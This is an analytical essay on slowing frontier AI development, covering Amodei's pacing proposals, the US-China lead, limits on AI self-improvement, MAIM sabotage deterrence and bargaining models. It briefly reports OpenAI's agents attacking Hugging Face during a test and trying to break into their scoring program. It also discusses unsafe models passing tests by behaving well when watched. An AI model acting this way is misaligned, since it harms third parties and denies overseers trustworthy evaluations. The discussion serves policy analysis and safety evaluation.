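Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, but he doesn't want to halt training. He gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack. It did little harm, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet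 with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thinks the same proposal made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

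His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

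The second step needs government help because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei wants a waiver for such agreements. Without one, each company can use only its lead over the next company to slow down, and that lead is much shorter than the national one.

Even a joint slowdown has a limit. In a passage quoted by Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI who studies Chinese AI, Amodei says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. The budget above implies the same limit if the follower keeps its pace. But a lead of seven months then allows only seven extra months, and Amodei wants 12 to 24. He therefore needs a longer lead or a slower follower, which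 is why he also calls for tighter chip controls and measures against distillation.

The United States can slow down and still widen its lead if its restrictions slow the follower more than it slows itself, though The New Indian Express argues that it can't sensibly do both. The same article raises a better objection, about the follower's motives. It cites a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that includes a case where the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the article, greater fear of a catastrophe on the follower's part would end this situation, but a shortage of chips would not. Restrictions can slow the sprint without removing the follower's reason for it.

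### Would slowing down cost the lead?

In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that if American AI developers slowed down, Chinese developers would slow too, because they save time and money by following closely behind. This contradicts the usual assumption that China would continue at the same speed and eventually take the lead. ChinaTalk calls this close following "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. It includes distillation, cheaper second-hand data, proven methods and stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven.

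ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. The first limits what companies put into development, such as their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. This is partly because each step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a company that gives up half its chips still makes more than half as much progress.

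The earlier conversion from chips to months, 3.25 months for each doubling, gives a rough idea of how much lead American developers would give up by limiting themselves. The table shows the lead they would have if they kept their limits in place long enough for the full effect to appear.

| Computing power kept | Lead with no drafting | If drafting closes 6.5 months | If drafting closes half the gap |
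|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (16 times China's) | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | about 5 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |

The last two columns differ widely, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The last column is more plausible when the gap is small, because a follower has little to copy from a leader that is barely ahead. But a deep cut would be risky, because it relies on that assumption being correct.

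In ChinaTalk's second scenario, development continues at the same pace, but companies must test finished models for longer before releasing them. Suppose drafting is worth six months to Chinese developers and American companies delay every release by six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even widen. It also acknowledges that this isn't really pacing, because capability grows as fast as before.

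Delaying a model's release would protect the public from a model that helps criminals, but it would do much less about one that escapes control inside the company. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. An unreleased model can also keep helping to build its successor, and a spy can steal it.

There is some evidence that followers slow down when they lose access to the leader. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu's next flagship model is behind schedule, partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but it reportedly expects to need 12 or more if a US rule that took effect in November cuts off its rented chips abroad entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would be moving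 at half speed, and a leader that had also halved its pace would stay ahead of it indefinitely. However, the article's sources are anonymous, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains the quality of its current model. The evidence also concerns the effects of blocking followers, not of slowing the leader, so it supports only part of ChinaTalk's case.

Parrack (2026) is also optimistic in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, but for a different reason. He thinks the US's real advantage is its computing power for AI, about nine times China's, rather than its lead of a few months in research. As AI systems take over more work, a country with more chips can increasingly run more AI researchers, AI workers and experiments, so it could slow down for a while and still have the means to speed up again.

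Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies can't. If four American companies each had a quarter of the American total, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a united Chinese project. By the same conversion as before, that would give each a lead of less than four months, even without distillation. His argument is therefore much stronger for a government that can combine or coordinate its companies than for a single company acting alone.

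### How large a lead is enough?

On a visit to Washington, several people told Qian that the United States should get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. "Get ahead first" could then become a permanent argument against slowing down.

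Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people keep finding other reasons to believe that China is about to win. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power can't make up for missing chips. Another is that some prominent researchers have gone home to China, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. She thinks neither would matter much during a period of pacing.

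She is right that a leader can't reach a target it hasn't set. But showing that China is behind doesn't show that the lead is long enough for the work alignment needs. Suppose alignment needs ten extra months and the leader wants to finish two months ahead. It needs a 12-month lead if the follower keeps going at full speed, but only seven months if the leader halves its pace and the follower slows to three-quarters of its own. A government could set such a target in advance and hold itself to it if it knew how much time alignment needs, but no one can say whether that is ten months or a hundred.

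### Speed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation based on the idea. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to independent testing and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit the use of AI to improve AI, and block models that reach certain capability levels without corresponding improvements in safety and security. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

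Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes the proposed speed limit. For 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities, the model couldn't contribute to research on improving future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. During the waiting period, the model can still work on security, alignment and safety once the company has cleared it for internal use.

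How much this slows development depends on how much the new model would have helped. The two cases below use invented figures. In the first, the new model doubles the speed of research and could build its successor in 120 days. In the second, it works ten times as fast as the old model and could build its successor in 12 days. In both, the old model keeps working during the wait.

| Waiting period | Time to the successor, research twice as fast | Time to the successor, research ten times as fast |
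|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 12 days |
| 14 days | 127 days | 25 days |
| 60 days | 150 days | 66 days |
| 90 days | 165 days | 93 days |

The rule would slow research little while AI gives it a modest boost, and would constrain it mainly if progress exploded. A 90-day wait would limit a company that depended on the new models to about four generations a year, however fast those models became. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow up to 26, so its experiment tests the procedure more than it limits speed.

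A company could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of them "significantly greater" than the last. Compliance would also be hard to check because, as the New Indian Express points out, outsiders cannot distinguish a data centre that is building a new model from one that is answering customers' everyday questions. The speed limit therefore needs embedded evaluators, at least until someone invents a way to measure self-improvement remotely.

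In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity agrees that people must keep control of how AI develops, and would support laws to ensure it. But using AI to improve AI is an old practice in the field, and the author fears that rules against it will sacrifice medical progress, economic growth and national security to prevent a much narrower danger. A waiting period that exempts safety work would meet part of this objection, but it would still delay the useful products of capability research.

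People also disagree about how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, which measures the length of tasks models can do, studied Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Critics quoted by Hyperdimensional complain that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version, and suggest that faster spending on chips explains the faster improvement. If METR is right and the followers haven't sped up to match, Anthropic could halve its pace, returning to its earlier speed, without losing ground to them.

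### A delay of six weeks

Along with his November proposals, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision, and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer choosing to give up part of its lead.

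According to Mathur, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, after moving dozens earlier. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Much of this work protects Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

Six weeks is about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China and would be about 70% of a two-month lead over another American company, which is why Amodei calls the delay substantial. But Anthropic is continuing other research in the meantime, so it will probably fall back by less than six weeks. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently didn't think caution would ruin the company.

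### Does extra time produce alignment?

The value of the extra time depends on how much each month of work reduces the risk from a misaligned system, which nobody has measured. Suppose a leader's system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If each month of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, as in the earlier example, seven extra months reduce it to 19% and 14 months to 9%. If each month removes only a fiftieth, the same periods reduce it to 35% and 30%, so doubling the extra time makes little difference.

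Amodei's comparison with bacteria is a reason to save the lead until systems are close to the dangerous level. If work on 2023 models would have taught researchers little about 2026 models, work on today's models may teach them little about superintelligence. Systems closer to the dangerous level would teach researchers more and could do more of the research themselves. But a leader that waits may find that a spy has copied its model or that its lead was smaller than it thought. It would also rely on research by systems it had more reason to distrust.

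Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complains that Amodei claims without argument that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small. He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he has doubts about more powerful systems. If aligning those requires an idea that nobody has had yet, 100 more engineers and a few more months may not produce it.

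*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, suggests how to act without settling the question. More than 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed for pacing. As Fist and Khan read it, the letter rests on the assumptions that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that being able to slow down is a good way to handle the risk. They think the government should prepare now, choosing policies that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown. This is sensible because a government can't build monitoring in the week it needs to slow down. Their proposal leaves open how long a slowdown would have to last.

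### Could anyone tell when the work is done?

A leader also has to decide when to stop testing. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Anthropic would know this. A company that has spent years and billions of dollars on a system will be inclined to treat an unclear test result as a pass.

Suppose the leader thinks there is a 60% chance that its system is safe. It runs a test that every safe system passes and that catches nine out of ten unsafe ones. If the system passes, the leader can raise its estimate to 94%. If the test catches only half of the unsafe systems, a pass raises the estimate to 75%. If unsafe systems have learned to behave well under observation, so that the test catches only one in ten, a pass raises it to 62.5%. Repeating a test of that kind for seven months might make the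 leader more confident without making it safer, because an unsafe system that passes once can probably pass again.

The Hugging Face attack shows that this is a practical problem, because the agents tried to break into the program that scored them. A stronger system might succeed, and its developers would then see only good results.

Outside evaluators can help with part of this, because they have less reason than the company to want a passing result. But they can't detect a fault that no known method reveals, and they need to see everything the company sees. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have given evaluators less access than an employee has, because full access is expensive and would expose trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write its risk reports to satisfy the rules without revealing much. In that case, a regulator deciding whether safety had kept up with capability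 would depend on the judgement of the company that wanted to proceed.

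## What rivals may do before the lead becomes decisive

A leader that plans to spend months on testing assumes that its rivals will leave it alone during that time. A follower that expects to end up unable to resist the leader may prefer to act while it still can, by corrupting the leader's training runs, bombing its data centres or going to war. It may do so even if the leader means no harm, because it can't count on the leader's intentions staying the same.

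### The commitment problem

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why rational states sometimes fight, although war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his explanations is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise to treat a declining one well, but once it is stronger it will gain by breaking the promise, and no court can enforce it. The declining state foresees this and may attack early. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that the danger comes from large and rapid shifts in power. If the shift is big enough, nothing the rising state can hand over today makes up for what the declining state would lose later.

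In this example, everything the two states disagree about is worth 1. The follower has a 50% chance of winning a war now and would have a 10% chance once the leader was dominant. War would do it 0.15 of damage, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.15, or 0.35. If the follower waits and the leader never becomes dominant, the follower is strong enough to get about 0.5 by bargaining. If the leader does become dominant, the follower can expect only 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.4q, where q is the chance of dominance. This is less than 0.35 if q is above 37.5%, so the follower prefers to fight now if it thinks dominance is more likely than that.

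Both sides would do better than this if the leader could guarantee the follower 0.4 for good. The follower would then have no reason to attack, and the leader would keep 0.6 without a war. But the follower knows that a dominant leader could cut the 0.4 to 0.1 at any time.

The threshold depends heavily on how much the follower would lose from the action itself. If that loss is 0.4 or more, which a nuclear war would surely exceed, the follower never prefers war. Sabotage involves a much smaller loss. If a cyberattack sets the follower back 0.02 and has an even chance of stopping the leader for good, it is worth trying once dominance is more than 10% likely. The follower is therefore more likely to begin with sabotage than with an invasion, though the leader's response could still lead to war.

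Fearon doubts that AI makes this problem serious enough to justify drastic action. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that if high-level AI is unlikely to end vulnerability to nuclear attack, it is hard to see why a rival getting there first should cause panic, an intense arms race or a pre-emptive strike. In terms of the example, he thinks dominance is improbable and that a nuclear-armed follower would remain fairly strong anyway. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly puts the chance of dominance at 50% has the same reason to attack as it would if the estimate were correct.

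### The Manhattan Trap

People who want to race to superintelligence usually think of preventive action as something their own country might take. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) asks what a rival would do if it reasoned the same way. The paper grants two assumptions that the case for racing needs: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival. On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and would have reason to stop it. They would have to act before the system was finished, since by assumption nothing could deter its owner afterwards.

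Rivals could attack without starting an all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman expect an attacker to consider cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, gambling that the United States would keep its response limited. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

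The United States might avoid an attack if China did not grasp what was at stake, but then China would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might try to hide its project, but the project's electricity use, supply chain and researchers' movements would be hard to conceal. China might also hold off if it thought its chance of winning the race was good enough that a war wasn't worth the risk. The race would then be very close, and the American project would lack the spare months for safety that advocates of racing count on.

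If foreign spies can steal from the project, the rival keeps up and the lead is worth little. Tight security can prevent the theft, but it leaves force as the rival's only option. Concentrating the work in a few places to guard it also makes a single attack more damaging.

This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge, it doesn't apply to a country that only wants to stay ahead in technology generally. They are also too quick to dismiss the case in which the rival doesn't understand its position. China could be working hard on superintelligence without realising how close the American project was, and there would then be a race but no attack. Something like this may be true today. Michael Mazarr of RAND reports that most studies of official Chinese views find no sense of an approaching strategic defeat, though he adds in *Promoting Stability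 on the Path to Superintelligence* that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared. It would be risky for the leader to rely on its rival's ignorance, because one announcement could end it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which a state has reason to race only if it expects its rival to race. The same is true of the coordination game in Abraham and colleagues' model. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back.

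The case for cooperation depends mostly on the low value of winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% sure that its rival would cooperate before doing so itself, and if it were above 10, the states would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep the value low because a lone winner still risks provoking a war, losing control of its system, or giving a small group at home the power to take over.

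In another example, the risk of war reverses the decision to build superintelligence. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one, with equally bad results, if the United States holds back. If it cares only about survival, the United States will build. But if its project also had a 15% chance of provoking a ruinous war, building would carry a 23.5% risk of disaster, and holding back would be safer.

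### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed using the threat of preventive action to keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to restrain nuclear powers. If a state tried to become the only one with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and because every state knows this, none should try.

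The sabotage would come in steps. A rival would start with espionage, to learn how far the project had got, and then secretly spoil its training runs. If the developer carried on, the rival could openly attack its data centres or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally destroy the data centres with missiles or bombs. Each step would warn the developer that a harsher one might follow.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states can already do this. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it wants for research.

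Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The comparison supports their claim that states will use force against a dangerous programme, but attacking a data centre in the United States or China would be far riskier, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons and Iran could not.

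MAIM is stable only if rivals can see roughly what a project is doing and can sabotage it in some way. Developers must also know what would provoke an attack and expect attacks to end if they stop the work that provoked them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to discuss their red lines, agree on ladders of escalation, and eventually accept inspections. They also want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. The main red line Hendrycks and Khoja propose is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could move to an arrangement that is easier to verify.

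### Objections to MAIM

Many critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI research to know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this weakness is greater than the proposal acknowledges. In an example with invented figures, there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has secretly begun fully automated AI research. An intelligence service would detect this 80% of the time, but it would also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years when nothing was going on. Only about 30% of its alarms would be real, so if a government attacked after every alarm, most of its attacks would be responses to false alarms.

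Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility endangers any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that their inspection proposals would improve visibility. They are right that nervous governments might attack even without MAIM. But a state that has publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under more pressure to act on a doubtful alarm, because doing nothing would make its next threat less believable.

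The red lines are also vague. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky founded, calls them unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "AGI" would be useless, but think some ambiguity helps. American generals have hinted that a devastating cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. But crossing a line in AI research is harder to recognize than blacking out a rival's cities. A developer whose AI does 60% of its research this year and 80% next year may not know when it has crossed the line, and its rivals know less. AI already seems to be speeding up research at the leading companies, so a gradual approach to the threshold looks more likely than a sudden crossing.

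Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that fully automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections are of months or years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if necessary. An earlier line leaves more time to respond, but it is harder for developers to accept because it also covers more ordinary research.

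Even with good information, a rival might be unable to stop the project. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and a developer could disperse its work further. But a saboteur wouldn't need to hit every target. If the leader is seven months ahead, spoiling one important training run could erase much of its lead. The leader would then repair the damage, move the work and improve its defences, so the next attempt would have to be more violent. The proposal's aims also conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and other outsiders, but much of the strong protection against theft that this requires would also keep out saboteurs.

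Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a further objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state has little reason to give in to the threat of sabotage, because giving in loses it the project just as being sabotaged would. If an attempt uses resources worth 5 and success is worth 100, the attempt is worth making whenever the chance of getting past the saboteurs is above 5%. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing every attempt. The threat would push developers towards less alarming methods and force a determined one to spend heavily on defence, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would delay developers, but it is much weaker than the original claim that no state would dare to try.

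The most serious worry is how the victim would respond. Mazarr says the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which two suspicious governments watch each other's research for an excuse to attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists uncertain retaliation and the difficulty of identifying the attacker among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither certain retaliation nor an identified attacker, because the sabotage itself stops the project. An anonymous attack could therefore work, but their answer leaves out the victim's reaction. A government that had lost its most valuable project might retaliate against the wrong country.

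Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor and its rivals are defending themselves. A rival might well agree, but the leader probably wouldn't, especially if it believed it was building a medical research system.

### The Rideout strategy

RAND's alternative is to make preventive attacks less useful. In the Rideout strategy of April 2026, Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to prepare for a dangerous transition to high-level AI, however that transition unfolds, instead of trying to win the race or limit its pace. The country would strengthen its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

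Mazarr, who has his own version of this approach, attributes peace in the Cold War to the fact that neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, so neither gained by attacking first. MAIM reverses this by requiring each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden AI infrastructure, defend it actively and keep spare capacity. He would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, though he admits that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

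The earlier example shows how resilience could work. When a cyberattack had a 50% chance of stopping the leader, the follower had reason to try it once dominance was 10% likely. If better defences cut the attack's chance of success to 10%, that threshold rises to 50%. The follower's own resilience also helps. If its defences raised its chance of winning a later war from 10% to 30%, it would prefer war now only if dominance were more than 75% likely, up from 37.5%. Rideout covers only American resilience, so China would have to strengthen its own position for the full effect.

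| | MAIM | Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| Source of restraint | Fear of sabotage | Attacks achieve too little to be worthwhile |
| AI infrastructure | Within rivals' reach | Protected and able to recover |
| What governments must detect | Progress towards fully automated AI research | New weapons and signs of attack |
| Most suitable if | A breakthrough would be sudden but visible beforehand | Progress is gradual enough for others to adapt |
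| Worst failure | War over a false alarm | A jump in capability that nobody can counter |

An anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), says that Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. It finds this contradictory because they expect the intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses in time, yet doubt that anyone can tell when a rival is approaching high-level AI. The contradiction is less severe than it sounds, because weapons other than cyberweapons usually need testing, production and trained crews, which are easier to notice than a change in what a data centre is computing.

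A better objection in the same critique is that resilience may not be enough if recursive self-improvement is fast. A follower with well-protected data centres could still fall too far behind to catch up, and surviving the transition would only postpone its defeat. Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, and that many discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. This seems more likely than a single leap, but no one can rule the leap out.

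Building defences can itself provoke rivals. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that China might interpret hardened American data centres as preparation for a breakout. A follower may also decide to strike before the leader's defences are complete, which is the commitment problem again. The leader could reduce this risk by protecting its projects early, while its lead is small and an attack on them hardly seems worthwhile.

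Even so, present evidence favours resilience. Leads last months and nuclear arsenals are hard to disarm, so the fear of sudden domination may well be exaggerated. If it is, Rideout leaves the country with safer data centres and better defences, while MAIM might lead it into an unnecessary war. If a sudden leap does come, MAIM could stop it where Rideout can't, but only if the rival notices in time and its attack works.

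### Secrecy, speed and openness

Fear of preventive action gives the leader a reason to hide its progress, since rivals can't sabotage a system they don't know about. But rivals are likely to assume the worst about a secret project if they discover it, and without information they may suspect projects that don't exist. Sarah Kreps, in her collection with colleagues, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before high-level AI, when states know little about each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that faster and more transparent progress could make relations more stable by shortening this period.

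Speeding up gives a rival less time to sabotage the project, but it may also provoke the rival to try harder. Suppose the rival has a 3% chance of successfully sabotaging the project in any month. A project that needs eight more months then has a 22% chance of being stopped, and finishing in four months cuts this to about 11%. But if the rush frightens the rival into doubling its monthly chance to 6%, the risk over four months is 22% again, and the leader has done half as much testing. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same collection, regards speed as a danger in itself because competition already leads companies to cut corners.

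Fear of sabotage gives the leader another reason to skip tests, because rivals can attack during the months spent on alignment. If the monthly risk of losing the project to sabotage is 3%, seven extra months of research carry a 19% risk. A pause that the rival can see and believe in would be safer than a secret one, since it gives the rival less reason to attack.

Openness helps most when the leader is less threatening than its rival fears. If the rival puts the chance of dominance at 40% and the true figure is 20%, reliable information removes its reason for war in the example above. If the true figure is 60%, reliable information confirms the rival's reason to attack. The leader then can't make itself safer just by telling the truth about its progress, and promising to behave well won't do much either. It would have to give up some of the advantage that frightens its rival, in a way it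 couldn't easily reverse once it was stronger.

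## Cooperation between the leader and its rivals

A leader can try to reassure a frightened rival by offering it part of the advantage, but will usually want something in return. It might share the profits of high-level AI with a rival that closes its own project, or slow down if the rival does too. The rival can refuse such a bargain, unlike a regime that a dominant leader imposes.

### What the leader can offer

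| Offer | What the leader might want in return | Can the leader take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the gains, such as money or new medicines | An end to the follower's own project | Yes, by stopping payment |
| Access to its AI system | Limits on use, and no distillation | Yes, at once |
| Advanced chips | Inspection of how the follower uses them | Not after delivery |
| Methods for making AI safe | A promise to use them | No |
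| A place in a joint project | Closure of rival projects | Partly, if the project is on its territory |
| Limits on its own development | The same limits on the follower | Yes, by breaking them |

A cautious follower will prefer offers that the leader can't take back. For example, it will prefer learning a method to getting access to a system that runs on the leader's computers, because the leader can later switch that system off. But offers that the leader can't take back also do the most to strengthen a follower that later breaks the deal.

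Governments hesitate to share even safety methods, which look like the easiest thing to share because the leader also benefits if its rival's system is safe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains why. Safety research can advance dangerous capabilities in general, or advance the rival's capabilities more than one's own. For example, the techniques that taught chatbots to follow instructions came largely out of alignment research and became the basis of a very profitable industry. Working together can also expose secrets and give a hostile partner openings to do harm.

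Some knowledge is safer to share with rivals. In the 1960s American officials publicly described the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones. The locks made accidents less likely without improving Soviet missiles. Methods for checking whether a country is keeping to an AI agreement may also be safer to share, since neither side gains much from them unless the other has them too.

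### When to make the offer

As the lead grows, the follower gains less from competing, so it should accept less in exchange for cooperating. But the commitment problem gives the follower less reason to believe the leader's promises.

Suppose the benefits of high-level AI are worth 100 in total and the leader promises the follower a share. The follower should accept if the share, multiplied by the chance the leader keeps its promise, is worth more than competing. The figures here are invented.

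| Leader's position | Value to the follower of competing | Chance that the leader keeps its promise | Smallest share the follower would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly ahead | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| Well ahead | 30 | 75% | 40 |
| Dominant | 5 | 5% | 100 |

In this example, the leader gets the best terms when it is well ahead but not yet dominant. How soon it should make an offer depends on how quickly the follower's trust falls as the lead grows, which nobody has measured. A dominant leader could still win agreement by immediately handing over something worth more than 5, because the follower wouldn't have to trust it, but by then the leader might see no need for a deal.

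*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) summarises a formal model by Stafford and Trager that gives some support for waiting until the lead is clear. In the model, if the two sides are not too close in capability, the leader has an incentive to share some of its technology in return for the follower leaving the race. A close follower would presumably want more in return for leaving, and the shared technology might put it ahead. The model doesn't show whether a seven-month gap between the United States and China is already wide enough.

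### How a shared danger can make a deal stable

Even a fair bargain can fail if each side does better by breaking it. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) models this problem as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest version, played once, cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries sabotage each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

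An example with invented payoffs shows how this could work. Before accounting for the risk of disaster, each country gets 60 if both keep the deal and 40 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that country gets 80 and the other gets 10. A disaster would lower each country's payoff by 200, and each country that breaks the deal makes a disaster more likely.

| | Each breach adds 5% | Each breach adds 12% | Each breach adds 16% |
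|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It breaks the deal alone | 70 | 56 | 48 |
| Only the rival breaks the deal | 0 | −14 | −22 |
| Both break the deal | 20 | −8 | −24 |

At 5%, a country does better by breaking the deal whatever its rival does. At 12%, it does better by keeping the deal only if its rival does too, so both cooperation and a race are stable. At 16%, it does better by keeping the deal even if its rival doesn't.

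Cooperation remains possible here because a second dangerous project adds to the danger of the first. In the models of Tan and of Abraham and colleagues, it adds nothing. Which assumption fits depends on the kind of disaster. A second project adds to the risk of theft or loss of control, because there are then two systems that could be stolen or escape. But if the rival's system would almost certainly kill everyone, holding back achieves very little.

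Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If China thinks each breach adds 16% to the risk and the United States thinks it adds 5%, China will keep the deal and the United States will break it. Shared evidence about accidents and failed tests could therefore help cooperation more than either side's promises.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a government either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the winner's advantage ranges from nothing to the whole prize. A selfish government has no good reason to take that risk if it expects to gain little from coming first, but it might if it expects to win the whole prize.

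Repeated play normally helps cooperation, because a country that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. Suppose, leaving out the disaster, that a country gets 80 in the first year and 40 in each later year if it breaks the deal, and 60 every year if it keeps it. Keeping the deal is then worthwhile if the contest has at least a 50% chance of continuing each year. But high-level AI may end the contest, and a country that expects its breach to bring dominance within a year doesn't have to fear retaliation in the next one.

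### Knowing how close the rival is

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when all the competitors know each other's capabilities. But according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners on safety almost guarantees victory.

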